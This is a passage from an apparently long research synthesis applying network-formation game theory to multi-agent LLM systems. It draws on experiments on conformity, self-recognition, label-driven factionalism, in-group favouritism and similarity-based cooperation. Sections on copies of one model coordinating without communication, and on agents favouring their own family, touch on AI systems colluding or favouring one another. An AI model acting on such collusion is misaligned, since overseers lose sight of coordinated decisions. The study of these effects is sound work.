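The figure rises from 40% for one agent to 54% for two, 67% for three, 88% for six and more than 99.9% for 24. The agents start with X more often but give it up more easily. Chance has less influence on the result in a larger group.

### Which results break the conformity condition

To apply the condition to the naming game, we can treat an agent's action as its probability of choosing X. If every copy would choose X with probability 0.6 when acting alone, and all of an agent's partners act at 0.6, then that agent must also act at 0.6. The simulated groups, however, generally moved away from their starting preferences. Flint and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, the only resting points in their equations for very large groups were complete agreement on one word or the other.

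By this standard, all three kinds of change violate the condition. Strengthening a preference from 0.6 to 1 takes an agent outside the permitted range, and so does reversing it to 0.

Once a group has agreed, though, none of its agents violates the condition. If all of an agent's partners always choose Y, their action is 0, and the condition permits anything from 0 to 0.6. An agent that also chooses Y is within that range, even if it would usually choose X on its own. Testing only settled groups would therefore miss the violation. Proposition 3 implies that copies of one model have a stable outcome in which they all take their privately optimal action, but these groups moved away from it.

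The violation may be smaller for checking effort than for word choice in the naming game. In that game, an agent earns nothing unless its word matches its partner's, so it has no reason to keep its first preference. But checking has benefits and drawbacks even for an agent working alone, and these could keep its effort near the privately optimal level.

If groups do shift their members' effort, families whose agents behave alike when tested alone could still form separate cliques. All four models had nearly the same individual tendency between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ-32B or Phi-4 agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents on "his". Effort might shift in the same way, so that agents of two families would all work at 5 alone, but one family's agents would settle at 8 among themselves and the other's at 2. If a link is worth 3 + sⱼ − sᵢ to agent i, the agents working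 at 8 would then refuse links with those working at 2, although they would all have formed a single clique if everyone had stayed at 5. It is not known whether this would happen if the families mixed from the start, because Flint and colleagues did not test groups containing different models.

The pattern of links can also affect what a group settles on. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded probabilities to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on different networks. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one of them, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents, and in every run with more, when every agent could meet every other. When each agent had only four partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000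 agents and all runs with 100,000.

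## Checking what agents know about one another's training

Pairwise stability assumes that agents know what every possible link is worth to them. But LLM agents often see only the messages others send them and any information about the others in their instructions, so they have to act on their best estimates of how hard the others work.

Mistaken beliefs about partners are easier to discover than mistaken beliefs about strangers. If A1 opens a channel to a careless agent, it gets poor results and can close the channel, but if it refuses a careful agent, it gets no results that could show the mistake.

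### How mistaken beliefs keep a network in place

McBride (2006), in *Limited Observation in Mutual Consent Networks*, adapted pairwise stability to agents with limited information. Each agent receives a signal, which is everything it can observe and always includes its own links and its own payoff. A network is conjecturally pairwise stable if the agents can hold beliefs that meet three conditions:

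1. Every agent expects to do at least as well by keeping each of its links as by dropping it.
2. Whenever one agent expects to gain from a new link, the other expects to lose by it.
3. No agent's signal contradicts its beliefs.

Suppose a link is again worth 3 + sⱼ − sᵢ to agent i, and links do not change effort. All six auditing agents work at 9, but each believes that agents from the other family work at 3. A link between the families would be worth 3 to each side, but each side expects 3 + 3 − 9 = −3 and refuses. Within its own family, each agent has two links worth 3 each and receives the payoff it expected. The two families can therefore stay in separate cliques indefinitely, even though they are equally careful. If the agents knew one another's efforts, only the complete network would be stable.

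An agent can also be wrong about its partners if it sees only its total payoff. Suppose B1 now actually works at 3, and A1 has links to A2, A3 and B1. These links are worth 3, 3 and −3 to A1, so its total from links is 3. A1 could conclude that all three partners work at 7, which would make each link worth 1, and keep all three links. Dropping B1 would double its total to 6, but A1 can't know this unless it can judge each partner's results separately.

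McBride proves that any network that is pairwise stable under full information remains stable when agents know less, because they may still hold correct beliefs. Hidden types therefore don't rule out the sorted network of Proposition 3, but they make many other networks stable too. In McBride's version of the connections model, some agents are more valuable partners than others. When each agent sees only its own links, type and payoff, a network can be stable if and only if no agent does worse than it would with no links. The proof uses the reasoning just attributed to A1, in which an agent credits its payoff equally to all its partners and assumes that everyone else is worthless.

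The clique theorem excludes some of these extra networks. For example, a coordinator might be linked to three assistants, all working at 9. If each assistant believes that the other two work at 3, the assistants don't link to one another and the network lasts. Finding such a network among LLM agents counts against the clique cases only if the agents knew how hard the others worked.

Letting agents see further into the network helps only partly. In McBride's model, agents observe everyone within a fixed number of links, so two groups with no link between them cannot observe each other and can stay apart. A network with no links at all is always stable. A public record of all links could help more. In one of McBride's examples, an agent sees two strangers keep a costly link and infers that each must be a valuable partner. This inference would not work in the audit, because two careless agents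 value a link with each other as much as two careful ones do. A companion paper, *Position-specific Information in Social Networks* (McBride, 2006), finds that not knowing what others are worth and not seeing their links lead to different kinds of inefficiency.

### Whether agents can recognise their own kind from text

An agent might be able to infer a partner's family from the way it writes. A classifier described in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) identified the model behind an agent with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. But that classifier had learned from labelled examples, and LLM agents without such training do much worse.

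When *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a text, their answers were close to random. Other studies had found that models could recognise their own writing. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement to differences in test design. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models generally did better when they chose between two texts than when they judged a single text.

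Models also tended to pick the better text as their own. Their accuracy was near its maximum against much weaker models and below chance against stronger ones. But this tendency doesn't fully explain their accuracy. When two models were equally strong by human ratings, estimated accuracy was still above chance for 21 of the 23 model configurations that chose between two texts, and clearly so for 17.

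An agent that assumes good work is its own would be poor at identifying other agents from its model family, but it might be useful for judging effort. If careful checking produces better text, such an agent would accept careful agents from other families and refuse careless ones from its own, as the theorem assumes. St. Amand and colleagues did not test this, or whether a model recognises other models from its own family.

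Conversation gives an agent more evidence about its partner's training. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had nine models each talk to an unknown partner and judge whether it was another copy of the same model or a different model imitating it. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.68, while the other six scored between 0.45 and 0.58. Longer conversations helped the strong judges. Claude Opus detected Gemini's imitation 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. Agents in a working group would not normally imitate one another, so recognition might be easier there.

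Agents can sort by family only if they can tell the families apart with some accuracy. Suppose there are three Family A agents, who work at 9, and three Family B agents, who work at 3. Two of A1's five possible partners are in Family A, so the average effort of the five is 5.4. If A1 can't tell them apart, it expects a link to be worth 3 + 5.4 − 9 = −0.6 and refuses everyone, including A2 and A3.

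Now let A1 judge each agent's family correctly with probability a, whichever family it comes from. If A1 judges an agent to be from Family A, the probability that it really is from Family A is

0.4a / (0.4a + 0.6(1 − a)).

A1 accepts the agent if this probability is above one half, which requires a to be above 0.6. With Gemini's score of 0.81, the probability is 0.74 and the link has an expected value of about 1.4. With GPT-5.4's score of 0.55, the probability is 0.45 and the expected value is −0.3, so A1 still refuses everyone.

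Even at an accuracy of 0.81, sorting would be incomplete. All three links in Family A form only if six judgements are correct, which happens about 28% of the time if errors are independent. A1 will discover from the poor results that it has accepted a careless agent by mistake, but the error can last if it refuses a careful one.

Models may be unable to identify even their own family. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight models correctly named their family in 35% of answers when their instructions didn't state one. Gemma often answered "Gemini", which counted as wrong. When the instructions stated a false family, the models repeated it in 78% of answers and named the true one in only 11%.

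Models have a reliable cue for identifying their own earlier messages, but it does not help them recognise models with similar training. According to *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), a model identifies a message as its own by how the conversation's format marks the writer's role, even if the model did not write it. The format normally marks a partner's messages as coming from someone else.

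### How agents grouped when they could see labels

Developers can make recognition unnecessary by putting model names in agents' instructions or message headers. Del Giudice and colleagues tested the effect of such labels in groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five open-weight families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). Some groups had the same number of agents from each family, and others had more from one family than from each of the rest. They ran each combination of game, group and labelling 50 times.

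The agents played two games in which all of them succeeded or failed together:

- In Leader Election, each agent voted for a leader every round. The group succeeded if one candidate got at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds.
- In Exclusion, each agent voted to remove another agent, and a removal needed about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeded if it shrank to the size of its smallest original family within 20 rounds, or 30 rounds for groups of 25.

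In every round, each agent also sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice, who read them in the next round. A third task used the Leader Election rules with 198 hard multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test. The elected leader's answer became the group's answer.

The agents saw either no labels, labels giving everyone's true family, or shuffled labels that gave every agent a false family. In further runs, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names.

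To find out whether the agents formed groups, Del Giudice and colleagues built an agreement graph for each run. It has an arrow from agent i to agent j if i ever wrote to j, and the arrow's weight is

w(i → j) = (times j's next vote matched the vote i had sent) / (times i wrote to j and j was still active in the next round).

If A1 writes to A2 in four rounds and A2's next vote matches A1's in three of them, the weight is 0.75.

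The edge density ratio is the average weight between agents with the same label, divided by the average weight between agents with different labels. If these averages were 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio would be 2. Pairs without an arrow count as zero, so the ratio depends on whom agents write to and whether the recipients adopt their votes. It measures homophily, which can exist without separate groups.

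For the groups themselves, an algorithm divided the agents into communities whose members often agreed with one another, using the number of matching votes. Adjusted mutual information, or AMI, then compared these communities with the labels. In general terms,

AMI = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (maximum overlap − overlap expected by chance),

where "overlap" is the mutual information between the two divisions, or how much knowing an agent's community reveals about its label. AMI is 1 if the communities and the labels coincide, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

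The correction for chance matters in small groups. If the six auditing agents split into the communities {A1, A2, B3} and {B1, B2, A3}, four of the six would be in a community where their own family was the majority. But nine in ten random divisions into two groups of three match the families equally well, so AMI would be about −0.11.

Del Giudice and colleagues reported "factionalism" in a setting only if both measures passed two statistical tests each. In the two games, all 24 settings with true or shuffled family labels passed, and none of the 12 without labels did. The pattern was the same for the science questions. The table shows the range of average AMI across group sizes and compositions.

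| Labels shown, and what the communities are compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; true families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.00–0.05 |
| True labels; true families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Shuffled labels; the labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Shuffled labels; true families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 | 0.07–0.17 |

With shuffled labels, the communities followed the labels much more closely than the true families. The highest values in the last row of the two games come from groups of nine with families of four, three and two. In such a group, giving everyone a false label forces all members of one family to share a label, so the division by label partly matches the division by family.

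The reputations of the model families cannot explain the result, because colours produced it too. When groups of nine were divided equally by colour, with each colour cutting across families, AMI reached 0.95 in Exclusion. The pattern also held after removing Gemma and giving all models the same sampling settings.

Writing style had little effect. Del Giudice and colleagues measured how well each model could predict the other agents' messages. In every condition, models predicted messages from their own family slightly better, but without labels this similarity did not produce groups.

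### What the labels cost

True labels made the groups slower and less successful:

| Task and number of agents | Success without → with labels | Rounds without → with labels | Thousands of tokens without → with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
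| Exclusion, 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 82.5% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
| Science questions, 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| Science questions, 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

Average success in the two games fell from 96% to 81%, not counting Exclusion with 25 agents, which almost always failed anyway. The groups needed about 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens.

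One run on a science question shows how knowing model names can lead a group to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the correct answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". It wrote only to two Qwen agents, received the wrong answer from both and adopted it. The group then elected the agent that the first Qwen agent had voted for, and answered incorrectly. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from agents and showing them only to the software that manages the group.

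### Why this is not the theorem's mechanism

In the clique theorem, careful agents refuse careless ones because a link to them would lower their payoff. Neither game gave agents such a reason, since an agent gained nothing by writing to a more careful partner and everyone received the same result. The theorem predicts no sorting by family under these rules, so the absence of groups without labels doesn't count against it, and their appearance with labels doesn't support it.

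The experiment shows that agents can sort by a trait unrelated to their training. One possible cause is a built-in preference for agents with the same label, which the theorem's payoff form excludes. Another is that labels help agents coordinate. Leader Election has many equally good candidates, and "vote for the Qwen candidate" is an easy rule to propose. But several groups can propose such rules at once and block one another.

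The instructions may also have encouraged rivalry. Agents in Leader Election were told that the leader would speak to humans for the group, and each agent in Exclusion risked removal. In one Exclusion run, an agent proposed a target because removing it would shrink the "Gpt" group while leaving "all other factions at 3". The stronger grouping in Exclusion fits this explanation, which the experiment did not test.

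The networks also differ from those in the theorem, where a link is a lasting channel that both sides have accepted. Here, an agent could write to anyone without the recipient's consent, had to choose two recipients each round while enough agents remained, and could change them every time. The agreement graph doesn't record such links either, only whose votes matched. A high AMI also doesn't establish that everyone in a community was linked to everyone else.

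Labels could still affect an audit in which the theorem's payoffs apply. If A1 believes that agents labelled "Family B" are careless, it will refuse to pair with them and never find out whether it was right. An experimenter could test for this by shuffling the labels in a task where careful partners are worth more. Cliques that followed the agents' actual effort would support the theorem, while cliques that followed the labels would suggest that the agents were acting on beliefs or preferences about the labels.

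### What strengthens or weakens favouritism

People favour their own group even when experimenters assign the groups at random. In the usual test, the minimal-group task, participants divide resources between a member of their own group and a member of another, knowing nothing else about either (*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, 2026). LLM agents show similar favouritism, even when they are copies of one model.

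In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) simulated groups of 20 agents, all running on the same model, and labelled half of each group "Kappa" and half "Tilon". In each of 500 turns, an agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment, cooperate with or criticise it, or take one of three other actions. These actions raised or lowered trust scores between 0 and 1. Lee repeated the simulation 20 times for each of six models.

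When agents could not see their partners' labels, they trusted both groups equally. When they could, agents in all six models came to trust their own group more, by between 0.014 and 0.100 on average. The effect was 34% to 80% as large when agents saw only the labels of the two agents in each meeting, rather than everyone's. Limiting how often agents could cooperate did not increase favouritism.

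This favouritism was hard to see in a count of actions. Agents gave compliments and cooperation more often to their own group and neutral responses more often to the other, but they did not criticise more often when labels were visible. The favouritism also rarely produced separate groups. In a network of pairs with high mutual trust, only two of the six models had more links within labels than between them. Lee assigned partners at random, so the experiment could not show whom agents would have chosen.

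Agents can also favour others who share an assigned persona, such as a gender or ethnicity. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, found that agents more readily adopted the opinions of others with the same persona, across several models and group sizes. Instructions can therefore make two agents "similar" in a way that doesn't depend on their model family.

How much a bare group label matters depends on whether agents give up anything by favouring their own group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in small societies, usually of eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups. Agents divided ten points between a member of each group, and in one of the two versions they could also keep points for themselves. Favouritism is the points given to the agent's own group minus the points given to the other.

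Among the twelve OpenAI models with a marked effect, a label produced a median of about 6 points of favouritism before the agents had any shared history, when giving points away did not reduce an agent's own total. This fell to about 2 points when agents could keep points for themselves. As in the first condition, choices in Del Giudice's games did not reduce an agent's own payoff, so label effects might be weaker where a poor choice of partner does reduce it.

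What agents had seen others do mattered more. When giving was costly, ten rounds of shared history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and agents extended this favouritism to newcomers with the same label. Chen then replaced the real histories with scripted accounts of how everyone had behaved. The table shows favouritism after four of these for a small older model, two newer OpenAI models and a newer Claude model. Chen hid the group labels when agents made their choices, but agents could still recognise the others by name.

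| History shown to the agent | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favoured itself | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone divided points equally | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's own group favoured the other | −5.0 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Groups favoured themselves, but this member of the agent's group was stingy and this outsider generous | 4.3 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

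Agents mostly copied the behaviour they had seen. This explains why GPT-6 Astra showed almost no favouritism in live play, where it divided points equally from the start and so never saw anyone favour their own group. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. The size of these effects depends on wording, especially in weaker models, and one rewording removed the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini.

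The last row of the table is the most relevant to the theorem. Agents on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group, while agents on the four smallest models still favoured their own group. When Chen hid the labels and gave the two candidates new names, so that agents could not connect them with their records, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models. Capable agents that can follow one another's records may therefore judge partners by their behaviour, as the theorem requires, even when labels are available. However, showing the labels alongside the records moved some mid-sized models back towards favouring their own group.

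These agents divided points but did not choose links, and the records showed how generous others had been, not how carefully they worked. If we treat generosity as the action, generous agents are better partners, so spillovers are positive. Cliques would also require generous agents to be choosier about their partners, which Chen did not measure.

In an experiment where groups differed in wealth, Chen offered agents a free move to another group, which was the closest the study came to letting them choose partners. Agents on eight of the 15 OpenAI models never accepted, and agents on six others accepted at most 10% of the time. Those that stayed usually explained that members of their group had returned their support. When the richest of the other groups invited them, 93% of GPT-4o agents and all GPT-4o mini agents moved, compared with at most 3% of agents on six of the models whose agents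 were most loyal to their group.

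## Checking for foresight and for agents that decide alike

Pairwise stability assumes that an agent deciding on a link takes everyone's current efforts and other links as given. An agent that ignores how the link will change these can misjudge it, even if it knows exactly how hard every other agent works. Pairwise stability also assumes that agents decide independently, which is doubtful when several of them are copies of one model.

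### When agents can afford to ignore the future

*Games on Endogenous Networks* defends the first assumption with a "revision game" between agents who do care about the future. They receive payoffs continuously, value later payoffs less than earlier ones, and can change their efforts or links only at random moments. Each agent has a clock that rings λ times per unit of time on average, and the agent can revise its effort when the clock rings. Each ordered pair of agents has another such clock. When it rings, the first agent can drop its link with the second or propose one, and the second accepts or rejects a proposal immediately.

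Proposition 5 applies to any fixed discount rate, if λ is small enough. If the agents follow a subgame perfect equilibrium (plans that are optimal for each agent from every point onwards) and settle permanently on one outcome, that outcome is pairwise stable. Conversely, if they start at a pairwise stable outcome, there is an equilibrium in which they stay there.

The proof assumes a finite number of possible actions and no ties between payoffs. Any change that immediately raises an agent's payoff therefore raises it by at least some minimum amount, while the later losses it could cause have a maximum. If the next revision is far enough away, discounting makes those losses smaller than the immediate gain, so agents who plan ahead act as if they were myopic.

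This is harder to satisfy in larger groups. A group of n agents has n clocks for effort and n(n − 1) for links, or n² in all, so the average wait until an agent can change something is 1/(n²λ). With 25 agents, opportunities for change arise 25 times as often as with five.

Pairwise Nash stability has a similar justification. In a second model, a randomly chosen agent can change its effort and drop any of its links, and then has a small chance to propose a new link. If that chance is small enough, the outcomes that survive are exactly the pairwise Nash stable ones (Proposition 6).

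Students choosing friends plausibly revise their links only rarely, but LLM agents may be able to change partners many times within one task, as they did in every round of the games run by Del Giudice and colleagues. If a developer adds up an agent's points at the end of the task, without discounting, a point from the last round counts as much as one from the first. An agent that can change partners often and is scored this way may have good reason to accept a link that lowers its payoff at first.

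An agent may not look ahead even when it has a reason to. Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016) had people form networks in an experiment and found evidence against both pure myopia and perfect foresight. Luo, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2020), in *Network formation with myopic and farsighted players*, report that myopia best described most of that experiment's participants, while many others looked a limited distance ahead.

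### How one step of foresight can undo the cliques

Take the earlier population of two Family B agents (effort 4 alone) and three Family A agents (effort 9), divided into two cliques. Each A agent gets 121.5, and A1 is considering a link with B1. Its estimate depends on how many reactions it takes into account:

| What A1 takes into account | A1's effort | B1's effort | A1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
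| Current efforts only | 9 | 4 | 117 |
| Its own best adjustment | 7.75 | 4 | 120.1 |
| B1's adjustment as well | 8.09 | 5.36 | 130.9 |
| Everyone's adjustment | 7.85 | 5.54 | 123.1 |

A myopic A1 refuses, as before. If A1 foresees that B1 will work harder once they are linked, it accepts. The forecast in the third row is too optimistic, because A2 and A3 will reduce their efforts to 8.42 when A1 reduces its own. *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* (2019) uses the term "limited farsighted" for an agent that overlooks such adjustments elsewhere in the network. Overlooking them doesn't change A1's decision here.

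Once efforts have adjusted, no agent works twice as hard as any other, so even myopic agents open all the remaining channels. One agent's foresight about one link is enough to turn the two cliques into a complete network. The payoffs of A2 and A3 first fall from 121.5 to 106.4, but all three A agents end up with 134.4.

Whether the link benefits A1 depends on the length of the task. Suppose that the payoffs are per round, that A1 loses 4.5 in the first round, and that everyone's effort then moves to its new level. A1 gains about 1.6 in each later round, so it has a net gain from the link in any task of at least four rounds, even if no other channel opens.

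The result also depends on how far apart the families are. The next table keeps the A agents at 9 and varies the effort that the B agents would choose alone. It gives an A agent's payoff after efforts have adjusted.

| B agents' effort alone | Separate cliques | One link to a B agent | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 121.5 | 123.1 | 134.4 |
| 3.5 | 121.5 | 119.5 | 128.4 |
| 2 | 121.5 | 109.1 | 111.1 |

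At 3.5, an agent refuses the new link if it foresees only that link's effects, but accepts if it also foresees the links that will follow. At 2, the A agents do worse in the complete network than in their own clique, so foreseeing that network gives them no reason to open a channel.

### When foresight produces cliques

To study agents who look all the way ahead, economists replace pairwise stability with a definition based on sequences of changes. Luo and colleagues take the idea of a farsighted improving path from Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2009). It is a sequence of networks in which each step opens or closes one link, and the agents responsible compare their present payoff with their payoff in the final network:

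- An agent closes a link only if it prefers the final network to the present one.
- Two agents open a link only if one of them prefers the final network and the other likes it at least as much as the present one.

A set of networks is a farsighted stable set if no such path leads from one network in the set to another, and every network outside the set has such a path to some network in it.

These definitions cover only links, but we can apply them to the audit by letting efforts settle after each step. With B agents at 4 or 3.5, a farsighted improving path leads from the two cliques to the complete network, because every agent that opens a channel along the way ends up with more than it had when it opened the channel.

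Among rivals, foresight can have the opposite effect. Grandjean and Vergote (2015), in *Network formation among rivals*, study identical agents who first form links and then compete. An agent's payoff rises with its own number of partners and falls with its rivals' numbers. They prove that a farsighted stable set always exists if two further conditions hold:

- When equally connected competitors each gain one more partner, all of them are better off.
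- Members of a small clique facing a clique with at least half of the agents are better off when their own clique grows.

The networks in this set have either two cliques of unequal size or one dominant group whose members are all linked to one another. In the second case, everyone else has no links and drops out of the competition.

A small example shows why farsighted rivals would exclude someone. Suppose four identical agents compete on a leaderboard. Each channel adds 4 points to an agent's score, each channel end held by a rival subtracts 1, and an agent can withdraw and score 0. If three of them form a clique, the fourth withdraws. Each member of the clique then has two channels, and its two active rivals hold four channel ends between them, so it scores 8 − 4 = 4.

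Suppose a member of the clique opens a channel to the fourth agent. The member's score rises to 12 − 5 = 7, so a myopic agent would do it. But this lowers the other two members' scores to 2, and each can gain by doing the same. When all four are linked, each scores 12 − 9 = 3. A farsighted member foresees this and keeps the fourth agent out.

Grandjean and Vergote point to the seed industry, where by September 2013 six of the nine largest firms were cooperating closely through cross-licensing and the other three had formed joint ventures with one another. In a standard model of firms that share cost-cutting research, about three-quarters end up in the larger group.

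LLM agents might behave like these firms if a developer ranked them all against one another and if channels between them improved their work. But we would learn little about training from the resulting cliques, because the agents in this model are identical.

Agents may also differ in how far ahead they look. Luo and colleagues study populations that mix myopic and farsighted agents, including a case in which a partner becomes less valuable as it gains other partners, perhaps because its attention is divided. They find that the two kinds may separate, with the myopic agents forming too many links and the farsighted ones getting the payoff that is best for the group.

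For example, suppose that a link is worth 5 if the partner has one link in total, counting this one, 2 if it has two, 1 if it has three and −1 if it has four. Four myopic agents who start in pairs keep adding links, because each new link has positive value to both agents, until all four are linked and each has three links worth 1 apiece, for a total of 3. Four farsighted agents can foresee this and stay in pairs, where each gets 5. They also refuse links with the myopic agents, who already have three each, because such a link would be worth −1. If models from one family planned further ahead than models from another, the network could therefore divide by family even though every agent was equally careful.

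In other cases, a mixture of farsighted and myopic agents helps. Luo and colleagues also consider payoffs that fall with distance in the network, where the best arrangement is a star but its centre does worse than the other agents. With enough farsighted agents and at least one myopic agent, the farsighted ones can steer a myopic agent into the centre. The resulting star contains no clique larger than a pair.

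### When several agents move together

*Strongly Stable Networks* (Jackson and van den Nouweland, 2005) extends pairwise stability by letting any group of agents move together. A group can open links between its members and close any link that involves a member. A network is strongly stable if no group has a move that benefits at least one member and harms none.

If efforts settle after each move, group moves can either reduce or increase sorting. With B agents at 4, the separate cliques are not strongly stable, because all five agents would gain by moving together to the complete network. With B agents at 2, the complete network is pairwise stable but not strongly stable, because the three A agents can each raise their payoff from 111.1 to 121.5 by jointly closing their channels to the B agents. An experimenter who lets agents negotiate in groups should therefore expect less sorting when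 the families are moderately different and more when they are very different.

Every strongly stable network is also pairwise stable. So where pairwise stable networks consist of ordered overlapping cliques, strongly stable networks do too, as long as no agent is indifferent about a link. Farsighted stability does not guarantee this structure. Luo and colleagues point out that a population of both myopic and farsighted agents can settle on networks that would be unstable if everyone were myopic and also unstable if everyone were farsighted.

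Fixary and colleagues instead allow a single channel to have more than two members, like a group chat. Any member can reduce its use of the channel, but an increase needs every member's consent and must fit each member's budget of time or attention. A network that passes this test, which they call coalitionwise stability, always exists if payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave in the strength of each channel. But the test covers changes to only one channel at a time, so it would not detect the A agents' joint departure, which closes several channels.

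### Agents that expect others to decide as they do

The three A agents could agree to leave together. If they are copies of one model, they might also do so without communicating, because the same reasoning leads each to the same decision. Kundu and colleagues tested whether LLM agents take this into account.

They gave each of the nine models a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. They told each model to maximise its own points and said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They explained that this meant similarity in how the two agents reason and reach conclusions. Each model made ten decisions at each level of similarity.

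| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp change |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, changing over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
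| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly because they expected to get more points that way. Arguments about their own points were common in every model, while concern for the players' combined total was mostly absent. GPT-5.4 mini tended to argue that defecting is better whatever the other agent does, even at a similarity of 100%.

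This difference reflects a dispute in decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause, and in a single round its choice cannot affect the other player's. Under evidential decision theory, it also considers what its choice indicates. If two agents almost always decide alike, one agent's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models had more favourable attitudes to the evidential view, so future agents may be more likely to reason this way.

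### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a solution concept. Let b be the probability, from one agent's point of view, that the other will make the same change if it changes its own strategy. When both agents use strategy s, this is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s).

The right-hand side is the payoff from switching to s′ against a partner who also switches with probability b and otherwise stays with s.

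At b = 0, the partner never follows, and the definition reduces to a Nash equilibrium in which both agents use the same strategy. At b = 1, the partner always follows, so an agent compares only outcomes in which both do the same thing, and an equilibrium must be the best of these.

The Prisoner's Dilemma changes over at b = ½:

- If both agents cooperate, switching to defection gives 1·b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b. This is no better than 2 when b is at least ½.
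- If both defect, switching to cooperation gives 2b + 0·(1 − b) = 2b. This is no better than 1 when b is at most ½.

The only equilibrium is therefore cooperation at scores above 50% and defection at scores below it. The six models that responded steadily did not always cooperate until scores were somewhat higher than that. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, keeping the cost of cooperating the same, the predicted threshold fell to 20% and then 10%. In line with this, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached almost full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%.

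In a group of n agents whose similarities all equal b, the probability that the other n − 1 all follow one agent is bⁿ⁻¹. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an agent's equilibrium payoff can fall below its payoff in the best outcome where everyone acts alike. The limit is 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ times the agent's payoff range, which is the difference between its best and worst possible payoffs. At b = 0.9, this is 10% of the range for two agents and 41% for six. The models also did worse in larger groups. In a three-player game about contributing to a common pool, only Gemini cooperated at high rates at scores of 60% and above, although the predicted threshold was again 50%.

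A similarity equilibrium does not always exist when b is between 0 and 1. In a pricing game with four possible prices, none exists when b is between 0.4 and 0.5. The concept may therefore yield no prediction, like pairwise stability in the clique cases.

### When similarity makes a link more valuable

Suppose each open channel in the network puts its two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where cooperating means checking results before sending them. Keeping a channel open subtracts 1.5 from each agent's payoff, so the channel is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to each agent if both cooperate and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 if both defect. If agents follow the similarity equilibrium, they keep a channel when b is above ½ and close it when b is below ½.

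If b is 0.9 within each family and 0.3 between families, the network divides into one clique per family, even if all the agents would be equally careful when working alone. The clique theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes each agent takes the same action towards all its partners, while these agents can cooperate with one partner and defect against another.

Agents sort this way only if a channel costs between 1 and 2, since they would otherwise keep all their channels or none. Similarity must also be above the threshold within families and below it between them, and the agents must act on similarity. Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini are as similar as two agents can be, but if they always defect, they will close a channel that costs 1.5.

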